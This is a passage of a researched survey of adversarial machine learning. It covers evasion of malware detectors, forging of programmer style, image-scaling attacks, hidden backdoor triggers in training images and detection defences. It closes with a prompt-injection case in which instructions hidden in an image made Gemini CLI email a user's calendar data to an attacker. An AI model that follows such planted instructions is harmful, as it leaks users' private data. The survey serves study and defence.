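The combination helps because a change that defeats one component often does nothing against another, or even triggers it. Text from harmless programs can lower the score of an Ember model but not that of the monotonic model, and adding a lot of it to the end of the file sets off a check. But false alarms also accumulate, since any component can raise one. For this reason, the team decided not to store harmless files in the memory, although doing so would have made repeated probing easier to spot.

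Five attackers took part. The evasion rate is the share of all working attack files that got past a given defence.

| Defence | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| The team "needforspeed" | 58% |
| The organisers' Ember-based baseline | 94% |

Attacks that added harmless content, guided by an optimisation method, never got past PEberus. Signing files with home-made certificates got 18 percent of them through. The needforspeed team, which also competed as an attacker, got all 50 programs through by encrypting the malicious part. PEberus only reads files and doesn't run them, so it had little to analyse. Most of the successful tricks therefore targeted static analysis in general. There were so few attackers and only two rival defences, so the ranking is weak evidence of how PEberus would do elsewhere, but the encrypted files exposed the same weakness that Arp and colleagues had acknowledged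 in Drebin.

### How detectors age

Detectors also get worse when no one is attacking the model. Malware authors write new programs and Android gains new functions, so newer apps stop resembling the training data, which researchers call concept drift. Pendlebury and colleagues showed that the usual way of testing detectors hides it.

A random split, like the one in the original Drebin study, mixes old and new apps. The training set then contains relatives of most malware in the test set, including families that would have been unknown in real use. Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

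1. All training apps must be older than all test apps.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise a model can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by Android functions that did not exist earlier.
3. The share of malware in the test must match reality, which they estimate at about 10 percent for Android.

They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Drebin scored 0.91 in a test that ignored the apps' dates, but 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following two years. MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app calls functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

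The share of malware in the test data matters as much. A version of Drebin trained on 90 percent malware scored 0.45 in a realistic test and 0.94 when 90 percent of the test apps were malicious. It detected the same proportion of malware in both tests, and scored higher in the second only because there were fewer harmless apps that could cause false alarms.

A single score for two years does not reveal how fast a detector declines, so they calculate F1 for every month and take the area under the resulting curve:

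AUT = 1/(N−1) · Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2

N is the number of months and fₖ is the score in month k. If a detector scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.7 and 0.5, and the AUT ("area under time") is their average, 0.6. A detector that scores 1 every month has an AUT of 1.

Over 24 months, a deep network using Drebin's features scored 0.64 and Drebin scored 0.58, although Drebin did better in the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that linear support vector machines rely too much on a few features, which can become obsolete. If so, the uneven weights that help an attacker also make the detector become outdated sooner.

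Retraining helps, but someone has to label the new apps. In active learning, experts label only the apps that the model classifies with the least certainty.

| Apps labelled each month | Total over two years | Drebin's AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

By one estimate, an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the first 709 apps, which brings over half of the possible improvement, would take about nine working days, while labelling every app would take 900 days. Raising the share of malware in the training data from 10 to 25 percent takes no extra effort. It reduced the number of malicious apps Drebin missed from 3,851 to 2,815 but increased its false alarms from 965 to 2,156.

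*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended study by Kan, McFadden, Arp and colleagues, covers 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It reports that performance can fall by up to 50 percent under realistic conditions. Drift was weaker in Windows and PDF malware, so the Android figures shouldn't be applied to malware detection in general. Arp, Kan and others had examined drift itself in a 2023 workshop paper, "Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers".

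If a detector misses a disguised app from a later year than its training data, the disguise may have worked, or the detector may have been out of date. For this reason, Pierazzi and colleagues split their apps at random, deliberately breaking the first rule of *TESSERACT*. Their experiment isolates the effect of the attack, but it does not show how the detector would perform after a year in use.

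### Is Drebin still a fair test?

Drebin's original apps are more than fourteen years old and no longer represent what people install, but its features have lasted better. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues examined the detector on the original data and three other collections, and found the features general enough to capture many kinds of malware. Kan and colleagues chose Drebin again in 2024, along with a deep network that uses its features, because both are accessible and provide stable baselines. They dropped MaMaDroid because its performance had levelled off.

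Adding newer apps does not solve every problem with the data. The extended collection still stops in 2018, and a model trained on this kind of data can partly learn which store an app came from.

Drebin is still a fair baseline for comparing methods if researchers use recent apps, test on newer apps than they train on, and attack working programs. But it is a poor substitute for a phone's full defences because its weights are easy to exploit, most of the strong attacks assume that the attacker knows those weights, and it never runs the app. Google was already running apps to look for malicious behaviour when Arp and colleagues published Drebin in 2014.

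## How can a programmer's style be disguised or forged?

Two programmers who solve the same task rarely write the same code. They may differ in whether they prefer `for` or `while` loops, or short or long variable names. Authorship attribution means using such habits to identify who wrote a piece of code. It can help trace malware, settle copyright disputes or spot homework that someone else wrote. It can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as developers of tools for getting around censorship.

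Like a malware author, a programmer who wants to mislead an attribution method has to change the code without breaking it. Malware authors can do this by hiding harmless, unused code deep inside an app. Unused code would stand out in source code that other people read, so the programmer has to rewrite the code that runs.

### How a classifier recognises an author

Attribution methods use three kinds of features. Layout features describe formatting, such as whether a programmer indents with tabs or spaces. Lexical features count words and symbols, including variable names and keywords such as `int`. Syntactic features come from the abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program are nested. For the statement `if (x < 0) return 1;`, the tree has a node for the `if`, with one branch for the condition and another for the `return`. A programmer who nests loops deeply produces a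 differently shaped tree from one who doesn't, whatever they name their variables.

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, combined all three. Fabian Yamaguchi, then in Göttingen, was a co-author. They started with about 120,000 features and found that 928 mattered most. Of these, 44 percent were syntactic and only 1 percent described layout. Pairs of connected nodes in the syntax tree were the most informative, and usually did about as well on their own as the full set. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the features. It identified the right author among 250 candidates 98 percent of the time, and among 1,600 about 93 percent. Skilled programmers were easier to identify than less skilled ones.

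A second method uses only the words and symbols in the code, so it works for any programming language. In *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification* (2018), Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues gave each term a weight that grows with its frequency in a file and shrinks with the number of files that contain it. They fed the weights into a recurrent neural network and its output into a random forest. This system identified authors from a pool of 8,903 with 92.3 percent accuracy.

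*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015), which Rieck co-wrote, reports that some traces of a program's author remain after compiling, even though compilers discard variable names and may rearrange the code.

The highest accuracy figures come from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Because all participants solve the same tasks, differences between their programs mostly reflect style, though some contestants leave in unused template code that identifies them. Ordinary software is harder to attribute, and *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) found that accuracy drops drastically on more realistic data. Most studies also assume that the author is among a known group of suspects. A 2026 survey by Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, found that research still concentrates on such closed groups and relies heavily on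 a few datasets.

### One edit moves many features

*Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* showed, in studies with C and C++ programmers, that people can forge a style by hand. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) then automated the forgery in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*. Their main obstacle was the problem-feature space dilemma, which Pierazzi and colleagues later built into their general framework.

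An attacker who edits the program cannot control how the features change. Moving a variable's declaration down a few lines changes several parts of the syntax tree at once. Many of the features that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used are counts divided by the length of the file, so any edit that changes the length shifts all of them.

Choosing the features first and then looking for code that produces them is no easier. A feature vector that resembles another author's work may not correspond to any valid program, because it can require combinations of syntax-tree nodes that the programming language forbids.

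Quiring and colleagues therefore edit the program itself and use the classifier's scores to decide which edits to keep. In this black-box attack, the attacker receives a score for every possible author but does not know the features, the training data or the learning algorithm. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier attributes the program to any wrong author, while a targeted attack requires a particular person, whom the attacker may want to blame for a piece of malware.

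The edited code must still produce the same output and look like something a programmer would write. The attack also does not change the layout, because layout is too easy to disguise. A classifier that used only layout identified 27.5 percent of the programmers, but 4.5 percent after an ordinary formatting tool tidied the code.

The attack uses 36 automatic edits in five families. The last column shows how much each family contributed to successful impersonations against the random forest and the recurrent network.

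| Family | Edits | Example | Share (forest / network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or move a block into its own function | 8% / 10% |
| Declaration | 14 | Store a number as `long` instead of `int` | 14% / 18% |
| API | 9 | Print with a different library function | 30% / 20% |
| Template | 4 | Rename variables to names that the target uses | 38% / 48% |
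| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove optional braces | 9% / 5% |

In the paper's opening example, two edits make the classifier attribute author A's code to author B. One replaces a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and the other replaces C++ stream output with the older function `printf`. Applied to a simple program that prints a list of whole numbers, they would turn this code

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
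    cout << x[i] << "\n";
```

into this:

```cpp
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    printf("%d\n", x[i]);
    i++;
}
```

To change the output function to `printf`, the tool has to look up the variable's type, because `printf` needs a code for the type of each value, here `%d` for a whole number. If the program prints decimals, the tool also has to find the last instruction that set the number of decimal places, or the output would change.

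### Searching for the right sequence of edits

With 36 edits to choose from at each step, there are about 60 million sequences of five. The attacker has no gradient to follow, and trying one edit at a time often fails because a single edit may not move the score at all. Quiring and colleagues use Monte-Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo, which explores several moves ahead before committing to one. The original program is the root of a tree, and each branch is an edit that leads to a new version. Each round has four steps:

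1. Selection: The algorithm follows branches down from the root until it reaches a version that it has not yet examined. It alternates between the branch with the highest average score, the least visited one, and the one with the most varied scores. This way it pursues promising edits without neglecting the others.
2. Simulation: From there it tries several random sequences of up to five edits and sends each resulting program to the classifier.
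3. Expansion: It adds these sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same edit share a branch.
4. Backpropagation: It records each score at every version on the path back to the root and updates the visit counts. Unlike the backpropagation used to train neural networks, this involves no gradients.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm makes the edit at the root with the best average score and starts again from the new version. It stops when the classifier gives the desired answer, when it reaches a limit, or when the scores stop improving.

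### How well the forgeries worked

The experiment used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 contest, in which 204 people had each solved the same eight tasks. Quiring and colleagues rebuilt both classifiers, trained them on seven tasks and tested them on the eighth, rotating through all eight. Without an attack, the random forest attributed 90.4 percent of the files correctly and the recurrent network 88.4 percent. The untargeted attack succeeded on 99 percent of the files that the classifiers had attributed correctly, reducing accuracy to about 1 percent. The files had 74 lines on average, and most attacks changed fewer than five. Against the random forest, these changes usually altered about half the features.

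For impersonation, the team picked 20 programmers at random and tried to pass off each one's code as each of the others'.

| What the attacker has | Success against the forest | Success against the network |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores and two files by the target | 77% | 81% |
| The classifier's scores only | 71% | 69% |
| A substitute model and two files by the target | 52% | not tested |

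On average, 77 to 81 percent of the other programmers could impersonate a given programmer if they had samples of that person's code. The network relies only on words, so a programmer's style is hard to guess but easy to copy from a sample. In one case, the attack needed only to introduce a new name for a data type, change a loop, move a declaration out of a loop and switch to `printf`. It did not use the target's own solution to the task.

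The substitute model matters most in real investigations, because police are unlikely to let a suspect query their classifier. The attacker trains the substitute on other files by the same authors. Of the forgeries that fooled the substitute, 79 percent also fooled the real classifier. The overall success rate was lower, at 52 percent, because some attempts never fooled the substitute. Both models had only three training files per author, which made the attack harder.

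To check whether the edits looked natural, the team asked 15 students and professionals to judge six files each, three of which the attack had modified. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ninety judgements are too few to show whether people do slightly better than chance. The study also tested only whether a file looked modified, whereas an investigator could compare a forged file with the supposed author's other work.

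All the altered programs gave the same output as the originals on the contest's test data, but they may not always behave the same. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that some replacement functions differ in rare situations, such as when the computer runs out of memory. One edit also replaces storage for text of any length with a fixed amount of space, so a very long input could cause trouble. The researchers still conclude that an attribution method is dangerous in practice if someone can use it to trigger false accusations. They recommend basing attribution on habits closely tied to what a program does, which are harder to transfer.

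### Why fooling a classifier is not anonymity

In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024) consider a developer whom a repressive state wants to identify. They know of no state that has used automated attribution, but they describe an incident in November 2023 when more than 20 developers in China removed their anti-censorship software from public sites at the same time, probably under pressure.

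The attacker is now the investigator, who has a list of suspects and code that each has published under their real name. Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.41 to an innocent colleague, 0.40 to the real author, and 0.01 to each of 19 other suspects. The disguise counts as a successful untargeted attack because the top-ranked suspect is the wrong person, but an investigator who also checks the second-ranked suspect will find the author.

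Horlboge and colleagues therefore call a program k-anonymous if an attribution method assigns the true author the same confidence as at least k − 1 other people. Ideally, this would hold for every possible attribution method, because the developer doesn't know which one the investigator will use. They prove that no general procedure can achieve this. If two programs by different people do exactly the same thing but their anonymised versions differ, someone could build an attribution method that looks for that difference. A perfect anonymiser would therefore have to turn both into identical code. Programs that behave differently would still have to produce different code, so anyone could test whether two programs are equivalent by anonymising both and comparing the results. No procedure can do that for all programs, so a perfect anonymiser cannot exist. Useful protection against particular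 attribution methods is still possible.

To measure such protection, the paper relaxes the requirement from identical confidences to similar ones. It takes the true author and the k − 1 people with the closest confidences, and calculates

u = 1 − (highest confidence − lowest confidence)

In the example above, with k = 5, the group contains the colleague, the author and three others, so u is 1 − (0.41 − 0.01) = 0.60. If everyone had the same confidence, u would be 1. The paper's rule of thumb is that a developer is protected if u is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of suspects. Here that threshold is about 0.95.

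The measure works best for comparing disguises against the same classifier. On unmodified contest code, the random forest scored 0.84 and the recurrent network 0.26, although both identified most of the programmers. The random forest spreads its confidence more widely, which makes programmers look harder to identify than they are.

### Disguises against an investigator who adapts

The team tested four ways of hiding style in programs written in C:

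- Normalisation applies 13 rules that make all code look alike, for instance by replacing names and simplifying loops.
- Imitation is the 2019 attack.
- Stunnix is a commercial obfuscator that scrambles names and constants but keeps the structure.
- Tigress is a much stronger obfuscator that restructures the whole program and makes it almost unreadable.

Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues first tested each disguise against classifiers trained on ordinary code. They then let the investigator adapt by applying the same disguise to the suspects' known code and training on the results. The first version of their paper (2022) gives exact accuracies for 30 contest participants, where guessing would be right 3 percent of the time.

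| Disguise | Forest, not adapted | Forest, adapted | Network, not adapted | Network, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – | 75% | – |
| Normalisation | 20% | 53% | 15% | 53% |
| Imitation | 12% | 69% | 5% | 56% |
| Stunnix | 37% | 63% | 39% | 50% |
| Tigress | 3% | 25% | 3% | 12% |

Imitation, which had looked powerful in 2019, gave no protection against the adapted random forest. The figures for normalisation and imitation are averages over disguised and original files, because an investigator might not notice these disguises and would have to handle both. They therefore somewhat overstate how well the adapted classifiers recognise disguised code alone. Only Tigress still hid most authors, but it produces code that nobody else can maintain.

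The final version adds 81 developers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The classifiers had to identify each developer from a project not seen in training. Even without a disguise, they were right only 28 and 35 percent of the time. Abuhamad and colleagues had reported 94 percent for 745 C programmers on GitHub, but with comments and layout intact. Imitation failed on the 81 developers' code even against classifiers that had not adapted, because its edits suit contest programs. The near-perfect results of 2019 are therefore weak evidence of how well ordinary software can be disguised. Tigress reduced the adapted classifiers' accuracy to at most 8 percent, still well above the 1 percent expected from guessing.

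Horlboge and colleagues looked for what gave the authors away by removing one piece of a program at a time, obfuscating the rest again, and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the author fell. Text inside the program, the choice of libraries and functions, and the overall structure all left traces. For example, Tigress hides text by generating it while the program runs, but the length of the generating code still reveals the length of the text. When the team removed these clues from the contest code, accuracy dropped to 7 percent for the forest and 6 percent for the network. They could do this only because they had the classifiers to test against, which a developer in hiding would not have.

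### When language models write or rewrite the code

Language models can rewrite code much more freely than a fixed list of edits allows. Horlboge and colleagues briefly tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on their contest files, but 11 percent of the results had invalid syntax and another 37 percent crashed or behaved differently from the originals. They left the idea for future work.

Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on ten Java samples. They asked the models to change the style, adopt the style of a well-known programmer or region, copy an example, or translate the code into C++ and back. They tried each task both as a single request and as a series of guided steps, producing 160 rewritten programs. The results depended strongly on the prompt, and keeping the programs working was difficult. Their classifier had learned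 to recognise projects rather than people, and its test files came from the same projects as its training files. A rewrite that fools it may therefore hide the project's vocabulary but leave the programmer's habits intact. Both models are several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

Language models also help investigators. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports that general-purpose models can attribute code to its author without training for the task. Its method for large groups is a tournament among the candidate authors, tested on 500 C++ and 686 Java programmers.

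A more basic difficulty is that the person who publishes code may not have written it. Attribution methods often assume a human author, as *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) points out, and become less reliable when a tool standardises the style. If two programmers accept most of their code from the same model, their code probably shows fewer of their own habits for a classifier to find. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) treats identifying a human author as one of five tasks. The others are inferring an author's traits, telling human from machine code, detecting code that a person and a model wrote together, and identifying the model. It attributes C programs to the models that wrote them, and *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) does the same for JavaScript using structural patterns.

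Language models' styles may also be forgeable, though the evidence so far comes from prose. According to *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), earlier researchers had told five chat models apart with 97.1 percent accuracy, and simple paraphrasing or translation did not remove the signal. Rewriting designed to defeat attribution can weaken it. For code, Pordanesh and Tan used a classifier trained only on original programs. An investigator could pose a harder test by having the same language model rewrite every suspect's published programs and training a classifier on the results.

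## How can scaling an image change what a model sees?

The attacks on malware detectors and code attribution work best with some information about the model, such as its weights or scores. An attack on image scaling needs neither, because it targets the software that shrinks a picture before the model receives it. An attacker can alter a large photograph of a cat so that it becomes a picture of a dog when scaled to the model's input size, and the model then correctly classifies the smaller image as a dog.

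Xiao and colleagues introduced these attacks in 2019. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues worked out why the attacks succeed and how to stop them. All five authors, including Arp and Rieck, were in Braunschweig.

### Two pictures in one file

The attacker starts with a large source image S, which people will look at, and a small target image T, which the model should receive. The task is to find a change Δ such that S + Δ still looks like S at full size but matches T after scaling. Either goal alone is easy: pasting T over S produces the right scaled image, and leaving S alone arouses no suspicion. To meet both, the attacker solves this problem:

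minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, so it is small when the large image has barely changed. The condition requires each pixel of the scaled image to be within a small tolerance ε of the matching pixel in T. Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 255.

Scaling computes weighted averages of pixels, and the weights depend only on the scaling method and the two image sizes. The attacker can therefore write scaling as multiplication by two fixed matrices, one for the rows and one for the columns, and use a standard solver to compute the attack.

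The attacker has to know the scaling method and the model's input size. Common software offers only a few scaling methods, and the input sizes of well-known networks are public. Xiao and colleagues also showed how to work out both by sending specially made images to a system. The attack doesn't depend on the model's weights, features or training data. Even a network that resisted every adversarial example would give the attacker's intended answer, because the scaled image it receives clearly shows what the attacker chose.

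### Why most pixels do not count

Suppose software shrinks a row of eight pixels to two. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies one pixel out of every four and discards the rest. An attacker who changes the two copied pixels controls the whole result, while the other six still show the original picture.

Other methods use more pixels. The software samples the row at points spaced β pixels apart, where β, the scaling ratio, is the old width divided by the new width. At each point, it takes a weighted average over a small window, called the kernel, that is σ pixels wide. If σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between the windows, and pixels in the gaps have no effect.

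In two dimensions, each pixel of the small image draws on at most σₕ·σᵥ pixels of the large one, where h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. The large image has βₕ·βᵥ pixels for every pixel of the small one. The share r of pixels that count is therefore limited:

r ≤ (σₕ·σᵥ) / (βₕ·βᵥ)

If the windows overlap, the right-hand side can exceed 1, in which case the limit no longer rules out any pixels. When software shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, β is 4 in both directions.

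| Method | Kernel width σ | Largest share of pixels that count |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16, or 6.25% |
| Bilinear with a fixed width | 2 | 4/16, or 25% |
| Area scaling | 4 | 16/16, or 100% |

With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker has to change at most 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels. These pixels are scattered evenly across the picture, so the changes look like faint noise. Attackers can make this easier by supplying a larger image. At 1,792 by 1,792 pixels, only about 1.6 percent of the pixels would affect the scaled image.

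The true share can be lower than the limit. When a sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, the bilinear method gives the neighbouring pixels a weight of zero, so it behaves like nearest-neighbour scaling. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, this happened at every whole-number ratio, so the true share in the example would be 6.25 percent instead of 25. In the image library OpenCV, it happened only at odd ratios, such as 3 or 5, so the 25 percent holds. An attacker who chooses the size of the image can therefore make bilinear scaling as weak as nearest-neighbour scaling, the weakest method.

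The underlying problem is called aliasing. Sampling captures a repeating pattern only if it takes at least two samples per repetition. With fewer, a different pattern can appear, as when a wheel seems to turn backwards in a film. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker adds fine detail that the sampling grid turns into a chosen picture. The usual remedy is to smooth a signal before sampling it, but a kernel of fixed width smooths too little when the image is shrunk by a large factor.

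### The same method in three libraries

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, a Python image library, and found that methods with the same name had different kernel widths.

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
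| Area | β | β | β |

Except in nearest-neighbour scaling, Pillow widens its kernel as the ratio grows, so its windows always overlap. Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch all used bilinear scaling by default. Caffe relied on OpenCV and PyTorch relied on Pillow, so the default left Caffe and TensorFlow users exposed but gave PyTorch users considerable protection.

An experiment with VGG19, an image network that takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, confirmed this. The team took 600 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and paired each with a random target image of a different class. The scaling ratios ranged from 2 to 10. A scaled image counted as a match if the network's five most likely classes for it overlapped with those for the target.

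By this measure the attack worked on all three libraries. Its lowest success rate was 87 percent, for Pillow's bilinear method. But an attack also has to stay hidden, so 36 people looked at altered images and picked what they could see from three classes: the source, the target and something unrelated. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants didn't notice the hidden picture in most altered images at ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted it, because the attacker had to change so much of the image.

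### Closing the gap

One remedy is area scaling, which divides the large image into blocks and averages the pixels in each with equal weight. Suppose a block has 16 pixels with a brightness of 100, and the attacker wants the scaled pixel to have a brightness of 200. For nearest-neighbour scaling, raising a single pixel by 100 is enough. For area scaling, the total brightness has to rise by 1,600. No pixel can rise by more than 155, so the attacker must change at least 11 of the 16, which makes the target visible at full size.

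Area scaling can blur details that a network needs. The altered pixels also still contribute to the average, so although the hidden picture no longer determines the network's answer, the leftover noise sometimes makes it wrong.

Quiring and colleagues designed two filters that repair the image before scaling. The selective median filter finds the pixels that the scaling method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbourhood, which is 8 by 8 pixels at a scaling ratio of 4. The median excludes other pixels that the method will use, since the attacker may have changed those too. A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so an attacker has to change about half the neighbourhood on average to control the result. The selective random filter replaces each pixel with a random neighbour instead, which is faster but lowers the image quality.

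With either filter in place, none of the successful attack images produced the target class any more.

| Share of images with the correct original prediction | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
| Unaltered images | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

The ranges cover the different libraries and methods. Both filters took much longer than nearest-neighbour scaling alone but were still almost ten times as fast as one pass through VGG19.

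The team then tested each defence against adaptive attacks. For Pillow, they allowed large changes to only two pixels per window and small changes to the rest. This worked for none of 120 image pairs with bilinear scaling and for one with bicubic scaling, where the target was plainly visible. Against area scaling, two new attacks always produced the target but largely overwrote the source. Most images required changing about half their pixels, and even the best case required changing 28 percent. Choosing a source that already resembled the target didn't help enough.

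To beat the median filter, the attacker changes the values of neighbouring pixels until their median equals the planted value. Quiring and colleagues proved that their attack makes the fewest possible changes if the neighbourhoods don't overlap, although in practice they do. The attack began to succeed only when the attacker could change about 40 percent of each neighbourhood, but changing 20 percent already left clear traces.

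### Hiding poisoned training data

Scaling can also hide an attack on training. People who check a dataset usually look at the full-size images, while the network learns from the scaled-down versions. Quiring and Rieck (2020) exploited this difference in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*.

They first hid a backdoor whose trigger was a black square in the corner of the picture. An attacker who trains a network for a client needs to hide the square only in the images that later activate the backdoor. An insider who can only add training images would hide the square in those, and could then put a visible trigger on a real object, such as a road sign. With 5 percent of the training images altered, the trigger worked almost every time, and hiding it did not reduce the success rate.

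The other attack leaves all labels correct. To make a network classify one particular photograph of a dog as a cat, the attacker blends a faint copy of the dog into many photographs of cats. The network learns to associate the dog's features with cats. The faint dog would normally be visible, but a scaling attack makes it appear only in the small versions of the photographs. This attack was harder to notice because it spreads a weak change over the whole picture, whereas the black square left odd noise in its corner.

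The researchers used images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which they first enlarged from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels. They tested only a simple trigger and did not try defences that look for poisoned data after scaling. The results show that the two kinds of attack work together, but not how often anyone could get such images into a real dataset.

### Detecting altered images

Area scaling and the filters block an attack but don't reveal that it took place. A dataset's owner may want to know whether someone tampered with it, and who did.

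Xiao and colleagues had suggested shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original, for instance by counting how many pixels have each brightness. In Quiring and Rieck's experiments, this brightness check detected 94.5 percent of the images with a hidden dog at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It failed on the black square, which is too small to affect the counts much, and was much less reliable when the attacker adjusted the hidden picture so that the counts matched.

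Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, developed two kinds of better detection methods. One kind examines the image's frequency spectrum, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Because the attacker changes pixels at regular intervals, the spectrum has peaks at regular positions. In the example with 896 and 224 pixels, the peaks lie 224 positions apart, counted from the centre. An earlier detector by Kim and colleagues counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, but harmless photographs have peaks too, for instance when they show a car's radiator grille. The new spectrum-based methods check only the positions where an attack would produce peaks.

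The other methods compare pixels. The clean filter, for example, repairs the image with the median filter and measures how much the repair changed it. A variant for small alterations does this separately for each patch of the image.

The researchers used 585 altered photographs for each scaling method and 585 unaltered ones. They set the thresholds on half of the images, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They tested on the rest, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

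| Method | Accuracy, whole picture replaced | Accuracy, small trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| Peak distance: how far the strongest peaks are from the expected positions | 100% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum: how strong the spectrum is at the expected positions | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Clean filter | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Clean filter by patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' peak count | 50.0% | 50.0% |

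Accuracy also depended on the type of trigger. The peak-spectrum method was right 93 percent of the time for a black circle, which was larger than the square, but only 79 percent of the time for a rainbow-coloured box.

The frequency methods did best until the attacker adapted. Adding weak extra peaks elsewhere reduced the peak-distance method's accuracy to 62 percent for whole pictures and 33 percent for small triggers, while VGG19 still recognised the hidden picture 99 percent of the time. Suppressing the expected peaks reduced the peak-spectrum method's accuracy to 63 percent for whole pictures, but at that strength the attack succeeded only 84 percent of the time.

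Quiring and colleagues argue that the clean filter withstands such attackers when the whole picture changes, because the attackers would have to defeat the median filter underneath. They base this argument on the experiments from 2020 and did not test it with a new attack. They also point out that someone might evade the patch method by spreading a trigger over several patches, and they recommend using both kinds of detector together.

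### When the attacker also targets the model

All these defences assume that the attacker wants to replace one picture with another. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) dropped this assumption and combined scaling with ordinary adversarial examples. In this attack, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after scaling, but with a slight change that misleads the model. The weakness in scaling helps hide that change in the large image.

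This undermines the median filter, because the attacker now needs to shift the median only slightly. An attacker has to raise many pixels, some by almost 100, to raise a neighbourhood's median from 100 to 200, but can raise it to 103 by changing only the few pixels with values in between, none by more than 3.

Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels and ResNet-50, a network with an input size of 224 by 224. The attacker saw only the predicted class. After 20,000 queries, and with the same limit on the size of the change after adjusting for resolution, one standard attack had these success rates:

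| What the attacker targets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 53% |
| The model and unprotected scaling | 90% |
| The model and scaling with the median filter | 67% |

The median filter removed much, but not all, of the extra advantage. Three detectors by Kim and colleagues also failed because the changes were too faint. Of the five defences in the study, only the random filter remained effective, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. On average, its output is the same as that of a scaling method that weights all pixels equally, so an attacker cannot hide a change in any of them.

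The attack also worked against a commercial image-analysis service run by the Chinese company Tencent. Exploiting the scaling weakness raised the success rate after 3,000 queries per image from 22 to 52 percent.

The 2020 paper's claim that its defence "prevents all possible attack variants" is too broad for the median filter. Gao and colleagues confirm that the defences stop the original attack, which works on any model and can produce any picture. But a system that uses the median filter can still be easier to fool than its model alone. Quiring, Müller and Rieck left the combined attack out of their detection study because it depends on a particular model and needs many queries. That is a real difference in threat model, but a company that offers its model online has to expect such queries. Even perfect scaling would remove only the extra advantage that scaling gives an attacker. The model's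 own weaknesses would remain, along with any in the numerical libraries and hardware that run it.

### Instructions that appear after scaling

Many newer models accept images of different sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large ones. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can also read writing in a picture. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

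In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which used a scaling attack to hide such instructions in images. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The program shrank the image, which made the hidden text appear, but didn't show the user the smaller version. Gemini followed the instructions in the text and used a connected service, Zapier, to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address.

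Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's tool for developers) and the AI product Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image while the model received the small one. The company identified each product's scaling method with test patterns such as checkerboards. It did not report how often the attacks succeeded.

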